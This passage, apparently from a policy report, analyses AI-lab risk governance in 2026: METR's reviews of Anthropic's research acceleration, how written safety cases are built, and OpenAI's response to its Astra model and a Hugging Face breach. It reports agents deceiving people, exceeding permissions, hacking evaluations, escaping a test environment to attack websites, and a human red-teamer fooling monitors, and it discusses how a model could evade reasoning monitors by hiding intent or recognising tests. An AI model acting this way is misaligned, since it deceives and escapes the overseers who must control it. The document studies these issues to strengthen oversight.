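On the same day, METR published a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

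The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. After October 2025, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. The confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the measurement is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

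Including unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with the trend otherwise unchanged. He thought that explanation no longer worked once the internal models were included. A slow stretch before late 2025 might still make the later increase look larger than it was. The apparent change in October 2025 is also a reason to re-examine Anthropic's February remark about steady progress, which the company made with low confidence and only a few months of data from after the change.

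The study also supports METR's doubts about relying on staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls that October, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, research might speed up by less, because an experiment that takes an hour to set up instead of a day may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may all fail.

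Whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace depends on the baseline. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase in pace. Taken literally, this means that if the pace doubled from 1 to 2, it would have reached 1.2 without AI's additional help. Anthropic would then be moving twice as fast as it used to, but only $2/1.2 \approx 1.7$ times as fast as it would without that help. If AI was already contributing to the old pace, the ratio of the current pace to the pace without any AI would be higher.

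Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, read the policy less strictly in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). In her summary, the pace must be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the doubling must be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to growth in computing or other inputs. On that reading, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She quotes a stock market filing from that week in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Zinner reports it did that month.

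### Why the cut-off came back

Anthropic had moved to overall judgments of risk partly to avoid arguments about whether a model was just above or just below a threshold, as with Opus 4.5's score of 0.604 against a threshold of 0.6. A year later, METR and Anthropic were again discussing a narrow difference, this time between 1.97 and 2.

The policy itself is one cause, because it still attaches duties to the automated-research threshold, such as a full external review if the public report is heavily redacted. A duty needs a condition that is either met or not met, and "low" cannot serve as one. A number is also easier for outsiders to dispute. Nobody can show that a risk rated "low" should be "moderate", but a reviewer with the right data can calculate 1.97 and question how the company described it.

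The return of the threshold did less harm than it would have under the old policy. METR and Anthropic could disagree about the threshold and still agree about the risk, because the verdict no longer followed automatically from the test. They were also disagreeing about something closer to the real danger than a score on short exercises. But when the evidence is uncertain, a company that would rather be below the threshold can still say that it is, without writing anything false.

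### What METR could see and publish

The terms of METR's work changed a good deal in six months.

| METR's work | Main material | Anthropic's control over publication | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report (May) | The report, a non-public supplement and answers to questions | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Misalignment, August report (October) | The internal report only | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
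| Automated research, August report (November) | The private report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information | METR described every redaction important to its conclusions |
| Study of research acceleration (November) | Internal data and interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In May, METR explained that the veto existed because the review process was still a pilot, and that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic did not use the veto on either occasion, but a right of veto still matters because readers cannot know whether a company would have allowed a harsher review to appear. METR had some protection in the first case because Anthropic let it say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people could have asked why if the review had not appeared.

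For the November study, Anthropic gave METR data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Mowshowitz, the access covered computing use, measurements from several stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI was speeding up research, forecasts for a future model, and interviews. This was better access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

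METR kept control of its conclusions and could publish the main ones freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said these redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

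Anthropic's stated reason is plausible. Details of how a company doubled its pace of research would be useful to its competitors, and spreading them could increase the risk that METR was assessing. The details are also worth a lot of money to Anthropic, so a commercial motive would lead to the same redactions. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

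The redactions matter more because the hidden evidence was hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another expert with the same data might have reached a different figure. Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

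Across the four pieces of work, the public could verify less when reviewers had deeper access. Anyone could compare the May review with the published report and follow almost every criticism. Only people with access to the redacted evidence could check the acceleration study this way, although it answered a more important question with much better data. Deeper access did let reviewers compare "not yet by a factor of 2" with the private estimate, which no outsider could have done from the public report.

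The reviews also came late. METR's November review appeared 113 days after the date the August report applied to. If Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in more than seven months. Readers learned only in November that the July models had plausibly crossed a threshold meant to give early warning.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to have the study at all. He suggested that Congress should see the full version, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it.

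## The skills and staff that written risk arguments require

The most serious faults in Anthropic's two risk reports had little to do with how staff ran benchmarks, so someone can be excellent at testing models and still make all of them. In one survey, the lowest answer covered everything from no chance to nearly even odds. Another fault was concluding "low risk" from "cannot fully automate research". A filter was also off for a large group of users, and a public sentence misled readers about a private estimate.

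An evaluator starts with a fairly definite question, and their job is done once they report an accurate score. They choose tasks, set up the software, and try hard to get the model's best performance. This takes skill, and better models have made it harder. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes long tasks on which agents appeared to succeed but had hacked the evaluation or cheated in some other way, so an evaluator who trusted the automatic grader would have overrated them.

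A person who defends a conclusion about risk has to explain what a capability test score implies about that risk, combine the score with evidence that can't be expressed in a common unit, and account for dangers that nobody measured.

### Dividing the claim

Nobody can directly test a claim such as "the risk from misalignment is low", so the first task is to divide it into parts. One way is to use categories that cover every case by definition. Anthropic's August report divides misalignment into known and unknown, and the unknown part into pervasive and context-dependent. The result, which Mowshowitz calls an accounting identity, is true but doesn't give testers anything specific to do.

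The other way is to list specific dangers, such as the report's eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe. A team can investigate each one, but the list may leave something out. METR took a middle course in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harm, and whether an attempt would succeed against the companies' safeguards. These questions apply to any plan an agent might have, including one nobody has listed.

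Written risk arguments require threat modelling, which takes knowledge of how attackers behave and how organisations operate in practice. Without that knowledge, a team leaves out a route to harm, and careful work on the other routes does not make up for it. Anthropic's February report left out the platforms on which contractors rate and converse with its models. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors had access to these platforms, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers.

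Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's claim that its list of pathways is sufficient. He argues that if a company names eight dangers and works out an answer to each, its success on those eight is little evidence of how it would handle a ninth. The eight would be a fair sample only if the company had built its defences without thinking about them.

### Matching evidence to claims

Next, the team has to decide which evidence supports which claim. For safeguards against misalignment alone, Anthropic's February report cited informal monitoring by staff, automated checks on use of its coding tool, reviews of code changes, security monitoring and reports from outside users. The report also used test scores, red-teaming results and staff opinions.

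Matching evidence to claims well requires a researcher's habit of asking what a result would have looked like if the claim were false. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* divides the question of whether test results support a claim of inability into three parts: whether the tests represent the ability in question, whether the results clearly show that the model did badly on them, and whether failing them means that the model would fail in real use. The reviewers graded the support as strong, moderate, weak, mixed or negative. They rated Google DeepMind's evidence much higher on the second question than on the third.

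A team without this skill makes claims that are broader than its evidence can support, even when the evidence is good. The habit is hard to break because each piece of evidence is sound when read alone. The two reviewers who did the grading found that the process forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the grades directly useful.

METR's Frontier Risk Report shows how much the choice of evidence can matter. METR gave little weight to benchmarks of a model's tendencies or to artificial demonstrations of misalignment, and relied more on real incidents, some of which companies had reported to it privately. In these incidents, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power.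 A team that relied on those scenarios might have reached a more alarming conclusion about power-seeking, while clean benchmark scores might have led a team to miss the everyday deception.

### Searching for defeaters

Someone then has to try to find flaws in the argument. That person must be good at imagining how it could be wrong, and must hold a position in the company from which it is safe to embarrass colleagues. Without such a person, nobody checks the confirmation bias that safety engineers have long worried about.

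In Barrett and colleagues' review of Google DeepMind's argument, two people each took one branch, examined every step, and then criticised each other's work. The team brainstormed ways in which a model inside the company could cause severe harm and worked out four of them in detail. It also wrote three counter-cases. In one, it argued that no set of tests on a model can be enough without evidence about the organisation that runs it, a principle that the aviation and nuclear power industries already accept. The review took about four person-months and produced one round of comments on one published argument. Anthropic has to produce a report on several kinds of risk every three to six months.

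Some defeaters have to be investigated by experiment. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes. If the monitors had covered those notes as they cover a model's written reasoning, they would have caught the researcher almost at once. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. If nobody had noticed this difference between a human attacker and an AI one, the exercise would have seemed to defeat any claim that relies on the monitors.

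Finding a defeater is also of little use if the developer keeps its conclusion regardless. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objection and then proceeds as before. Barrett and colleagues make a similar complaint about Google DeepMind, which called its list of defeaters important but did not estimate the risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

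### An illustration: three protections with a shared flaw

The most damaging defeaters undercut several parts of an argument at once. Suppose that a misaligned model can cause a catastrophe only if three protections all fail: an alignment assessment before release, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and a review of the code it writes. Suppose also that each fails with probability 0.1 (an invented figure). If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is $0.1^3 = 0.001$.

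Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a shared flaw, and that with the flaw each protection fails with probability 0.8. To keep each protection's overall failure rate at 0.1, its failure rate without the flaw, $q$, has to satisfy

$$0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95\,q = 0.1,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.063$. The probability that all three fail is then

$$0.05 \times 0.8^3 + 0.95 \times 0.063^3 \approx 0.0256 + 0.0002 \approx 0.026.$$

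This is about 26 times the first answer, although each protection, tested alone, is as reliable as before. Nearly all of the risk comes from the 5 per cent case. Adding a fourth protection with the same weakness would lower the risk only from 0.026 to about 0.02. Cutting the chance of the shared flaw from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, with each protection's failure rate still at 0.1, would lower the risk to about 0.006.

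An argument has a flaw of this kind if it relies on evidence the model could distort. A model that recognises tests could behave well in the assessment. If it can also keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, the monitor will find nothing there, and the same skill would help it hide a fault in its code. One ability could therefore defeat all three protections if the model had a reason to use it. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its models turned out to have strong covert capabilities.

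The protections are also linked because AI models now operate many of them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's monitors run on Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, Opus 4.8 reviews code changes, and a Claude Mythos model checks training tasks for incentives to seek power. Using several models helps a little, but Anthropic trained them all, so they may share blind spots.

An analyst with a background in reliability engineering would look early for this kind of shared failure, because engineers have long known that a flood can disable a backup generator along with the main one. The remedy is to find evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation. METR had one good piece of such evidence. The architecture of the companies' most capable models prevented them from carrying out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. A model cannot fake this limit, though a developer can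 remove it in the next model.

### Gathering expert judgment

When tests stop giving clear answers, teams ask people instead, so they need skill in designing surveys and interviews. Without it, a team gets a number that looks like a measurement but mostly reflects how it asked the question. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's survey of 16 staff were largely about this problem. The August report's estimate that AI speeds up robotics research by 10 per cent had even less support. Mowshowitz notes that it came from an interview with one person.

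Even people well placed to judge their own work can be wrong about it. In a randomised trial for METR in 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed they had cut it by 20 per cent. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with the tools. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it does not show how much today's models help. But the gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured times is a good reason not to rest a risk argument on staff impressions alone.

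Other fields have better methods for this. Analysts commonly ask each expert for an estimate in private, share the reasons, and let everyone revise before combining the answers. Barrett and colleagues recommend the same order for reviewers, so that the first person to speak does not set everyone else's opinion. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method in which experts also answer test questions to which the analyst already knows the answers. Experts whose confidence matches their accuracy on these questions get more weight. An AI company could test its staff this way fairly easily by asking them to predict which of last month's research tasks a new model will complete, and then running the model on them.

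### Stating confidence

Verdicts such as "low" and "very low" are hard to interpret, because even people who agree on the wording may mean different odds by it. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

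Readers can also misinterpret words for probability. In a 2014 study in 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from the United Nations climate panel's reports, in which "very likely" officially means a probability above 90 per cent. People took such terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the scientists intended. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence also included the numerical range.

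Anthropic's documents give no such ranges. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had called alignment risk "low" while the body of the document called it "very low". If each term had had a number beside it, somebody would probably have caught the error before publication. Earlier, Anthropic had called the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", so "very low" covered two different levels of risk. In August, Anthropic changed its rating to "low". Mowshowitz, who had read the same arguments, was inclined to say "medium", but without ranges nobody can tell how much the two assessments differ.

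A verdict also needs a statement of how good the evidence is, which is separate from the level of risk. A company may, for example, have only a vague impression that a risk is low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident" in an assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

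It would be a mistake to then calculate a confidence figure for the whole argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, safety researchers at NASA, reviewed proposed methods for doing this in 2017. They found that the methods could produce implausible results, and that their inventors had usually offered a worked example when a controlled experiment was needed. Barrett and colleagues avoided numerical scores partly because their pieces of evidence overlapped. The research therefore supports defining "low" numerically, as a judgment with a stated range, but not deriving that range mechanically from a diagram of claims.

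Written risk arguments require analysts to be calibrated, meaning that events they call 90 per cent likely happen about nine times in ten. Calibration is hard to learn in this job because catastrophes are too rare for analysts to check their forecasts against. They can practise on questions that are answered sooner, such as whether an outside tester will find a jailbreak within a month.

### Writing the report and keeping it true

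The report then goes out in a full version for many employees and a redacted one for the public. The writer has to make sure that the redacted version leaves readers with roughly the same belief as the full one, which takes honesty as well as editing. "Not yet by a factor of 2" did not do this, though it contained no false statement. Barrett and colleagues advise developers who withhold evidence to say that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where they can.

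In its policy, Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with what a risk report describes, or to track and report noteworthy departures. After a report is published, someone therefore has to check regularly that its statements about protections are still true. Auditors and engineers who know the company's systems are best suited to this, and they may have no particular interest in AI risk.

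The gap in the contractor filters shows why it has to be active work. A software flag intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging, so none of the traffic reached review and a search of the logs would have found nothing. After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also rightly concluded that the discovery made it more likely that it had similar problems it did not know about.

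Mowshowitz reports that models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic noticed only during a review prompted by events at OpenAI.

The people most likely to know that a statement in a risk argument has become false are often engineers far from the team that wrote it. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, and in March 2026 it announced a route for informal inquiries. The informal route may prove more useful, since an engineer who wonders why a filter is off may want to ask about it without accusing anyone.

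### Do structured arguments improve decisions?

Nobody seems to have run a trial in which some decision-makers judge an AI system from a structured safety argument and others judge it from the same evidence without one. The case for the method rests on its long use in other industries and on examples, such as the error about training that METR uncovered by questioning a written claim. Barrett and colleagues found important problems in their own review, which they offer as evidence that a structured method can expose them. But they had no comparison group, and six experienced people with three months might have found the same problems by reading carefully.

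The nearest experimental evidence, from intelligence work, is discouraging. In a study published in 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned some of 50 intelligence analysts to use the analysis of competing hypotheses. In this popular technique, the analyst lists rival explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. Those assigned to use it did not follow every step. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and the technique may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

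That technique is not a safety case, and the analysts worked alone on a short exercise, with no reviewer to answer to. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a sensible-looking structure makes people reason better. A company or government institute could test this directly by planting errors in a set of risk arguments, giving half the reviewers a structured version and half a plain one, and counting the errors each group found.

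Barrett and colleagues add that a safety case does not by itself show that the people in charge understand the risk. A chief executive can approve a 186-page document without being able to name its weakest claim. Barrett and colleagues say reviewers should look for evidence that the people in charge do understand the risk.

### Critics inside and outside the company

Anthropic's policy lists the duties of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves model releases under it, checks major contracts against it, oversees the resources for carrying it out, and receives reports that someone has broken it. This gives one person a lot of power over the policy. To address the conflict of interest, Anthropic lets staff send their reports to an executive outside the officer's chain of command, and complaints about the officer can go to a member of the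 Board.

Under the policy, outside reviewers also need experience of testing for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and in particular of how such tests can mislead. Their organisation's income and reputation should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it. Barrett's team all had strong technical backgrounds, but for some members the review was their first work on a safety case. People with the right background seem able to learn the format quickly, and that background seems scarcer than knowledge of the format.

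METR assesses whether a risk report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is rigorous, and whether METR agrees with its claims. Under its policy, Anthropic now asks reviewers to address the same three questions and recommend ways to reduce risk. In its review of the 2025 pilot, METR (2025) found the information clear and "reasonably complete", meaning there were few places where a little more information could have changed its opinion significantly. It found the reasoning mostly clear, with a few issues. In the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) again found the evidence generally clear, but the reasoning weak in multiple places.

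Separate grades let a reviewer accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it, as METR did with the February section on automated research, whereas a single grade would have hidden the difference. The scheme is weaker for tracking change because the grades are also in words. Going from "a few issues" in one review to "multiple places" in the next shows that quality declined, but not by how much.

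For the August report, Anthropic also used a new kind of reviewer, its own model Claude Mythos 5. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. The model began by stating its conflict of interest, and it described the section on misalignment as candid and largely faithful.

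It then made three criticisms, which Anthropic published. First, one part of the draft was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Second, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Third, Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment, when it could have published an abstract version. The review also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail.

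Claude's criticisms deserve much more weight than its praise. Staff can check a criticism against the company's own documents, so it is useful even if nobody trusts the model that made it. Praise is weak evidence because a misaligned model would offer it too. Within those limits, the exercise seems valuable for the little time it takes. No outside reviewer has had even 24 minutes with all of Anthropic's internal messages, and few could read much of them in that time. Anthropic's reply also suggests that finding faults was not the main constraint, since its staff knew about two of them before publication but ran out of time to deal with them properly.

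### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. Engadget was among the outlets that repeated the story on 17 August (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company described the change as streamlining ahead of a stock market listing.

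The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin added the denial to The Next Web's article and acknowledged that the publication should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

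In both accounts, specialists in separate areas handle separate risks, so the two differ less than the headlines suggest. The accounts differ on whether these specialists still form a team, and outsiders have no way to settle that.

The arrangement may suit OpenAI's framework, which sets thresholds and requires reports for each category of risk. Specialists in the teams that build the models may also learn more about them than a separate group would. But much of the work of a written risk argument falls outside any single specialty. Somebody has to notice that the biology and cyber safeguards rely on the same monitor, or that a danger fits no category. Jain could do that if the job leaves enough time and comes with staff to help.

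In the weeks before the reported change, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an event could fall under the work of the groups that handle cyberattacks, misalignment or the security of test environments, and if each group wrote its assessment alone, they could all miss it.

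## Capability thresholds that still triggered action, August to December 2026

OpenAI had kept its High and Critical thresholds while Anthropic moved to periodic risk reports. In August 2026, OpenAI faced a possible Critical result for the first time. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of tests.

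A model meets the threshold if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) It also meets the threshold if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. OpenAI had rated its strongest earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

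### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The controls included isolated test environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for its weights. The company also began monitoring Astra's written reasoning wherever the model worked as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

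This was the most burdensome application of the "cannot rule out" rule, because the protections for the next tier were not ready. OpenAI applied the rule more strictly than Anthropic had in February, when Anthropic acknowledged similar doubt about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could help a state's weapons programme and released the model with its existing protections.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company had rated Critical. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser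 and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

Evidence like this is hard to get in biology, where evaluators have to guess what a quiz score implies about a novice in a laboratory. In cybersecurity, evaluators can test the same browser that people use, so an attack that works in the test is a real attack. This helps explain how OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding in 25 days. OpenAI still had to use some judgment, because the threshold refers to "many" systems and the expert results it described cover one browser and one operating system. It chose the more cautious interpretation.

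OpenAI's April 2025 framework was much less definite about what should happen next. It required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a Critical model during development, even if the company had no plans to release it. The company also had to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework left these largely unspecified, so staff had to decide what they were when the model already existed.

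The rule's wording supports two readings. A strict reader could argue that it required a complete halt while OpenAI specified its controls, and that OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of them. OpenAI could reply that it specified controls on the first day and did not find Astra to be Critical until 1 September.

### What the Hugging Face incident caused

Astra is a less clear test of the threshold than it looks, because OpenAI was already slowing down after other OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face earlier in the summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both the attack and the Astra result as reasons for the slowdown. Its details, and those in the September post, make it possible to attribute most of the measures to one reason or the other.

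| Measure | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Stop running frontier models on research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet | The incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The incident |
| Monitor all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for models at Sol's level or above | Mainly the incident |
| Hold the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both |
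| Apply the strictest security controls to Astra, and pause work that does not meet them | The threshold |
| Monitor every other use of Astra with tools | The threshold |
| Restrict access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities at release | The threshold |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results.)

The two-week pause covered some of Astra's training, but OpenAI wrote in September that it had paused after the incident to harden its training systems. Of all the measures, this is the easiest to attribute wrongly to Astra's capabilities. The reason for the hold on the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra, is less clear. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements for it were in place. It announced that Astra was Critical four days later, so it was evidently waiting for the protections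 to be ready rather than for a decision on the model's capabilities.

The monitoring starts with detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

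OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute needed to run the model being monitored. That is a lot of compute for a safeguard, but only part of it is due to the threshold. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever any model at Sol's level or above uses tools in training or tests, and the Astra result extended this requirement to Astra's other work with tools.

The incident also exposed a gap in the framework, which did not require the same safeguards during development for models below Critical. The model that attacked Hugging Face cannot have had a Critical rating, since Astra was the first to get one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring that model. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Capability thresholds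 are vulnerable to the same mistake, because they trigger protections only when staff estimate a model's abilities correctly.

### The argument for releasing Astra

To release a Critical model, OpenAI had to argue that its safeguards were good enough. It distinguished two dangers, that malicious people might use Astra to attack well-defended systems and that Astra might take harmful actions nobody had authorised.

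In a set of misuse tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts would be $1 - 0.915^{20} \approx 0.83$. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also relies on filters, monitoring across conversations and tighter limits for suspicious accounts. The refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of the whole system's safety, and OpenAI's September post gave no combined figure.

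To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI modelled a test on the incident, giving models very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took the opportunity in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. The size of the difference suggests that the training had an effect, though a model that recognised the test would also have behaved well. OpenAI cautioned that the figures describe behaviour under test conditions. As a further safeguard, it planned to monitor Astra's reasoning in public use and automatically stop actions that looked unauthorised.

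OpenAI concluded on 1 September that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It published this conclusion before most of the evidence, while it was still running a new round of red-teaming, and left much of the detail to the system card due at launch. None of the three posts mentions the Safety Advisory Group, so readers could not tell what the group had advised.

The company accepted some commercial cost. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. If the monitor flagged an action, ChatGPT users might have to review it, but for customers connecting their own software, the task would stop.

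### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In its August post, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It planned to revise the framework so that monitoring, alignment and security would work together throughout training and deployment. The Hugging Face incident shows fairly clearly why. A model caused harm while it was being tested, but the framework concentrates on what a model can do and whether the company may release it.

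OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes a different trigger, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

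Under this proposal, a team would have to make a risk argument whenever it wanted to continue training, whatever the model had scored. This requirement would have covered the model in the incident, and it removes the temptation to find that a model falls just below a threshold. However, it does not set a point at which permission to continue must be refused.

On 18 November OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. It also covers how OpenAI responds to incidents and discloses them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that models are trained without an internet connection, that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has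 reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the instruction. If the August targets still apply, the alert and human review before that instruction could take up to an hour. The automatic stop matters more because it removes this wait in the case most like the summer's incident.

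OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December. OpenAI (2026) had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, but that document explains how the company complies with California and European Union laws, and it describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The formal rules were still those of April 2025, while a series of posts described the practices OpenAI had adopted since the incident.

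### Anthropic's threshold and its stock market listing

Anthropic reported crossing a threshold in November, with much less visible effect. On the 18th, the day before its shares began trading, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated the automated-research threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the Swedish news report *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026). This threshold concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress.

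Anthropic had disclosed the decision eight days earlier in an amendment to its stock market filing. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. On 9 November, the day before the amendment, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had placed the model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The two November statements are compatible, because Anthropic based its decision partly on models it had not yet built. There is good reason to count an expected doubling, since benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. METR had already found it plausible that the July models were past the threshold.

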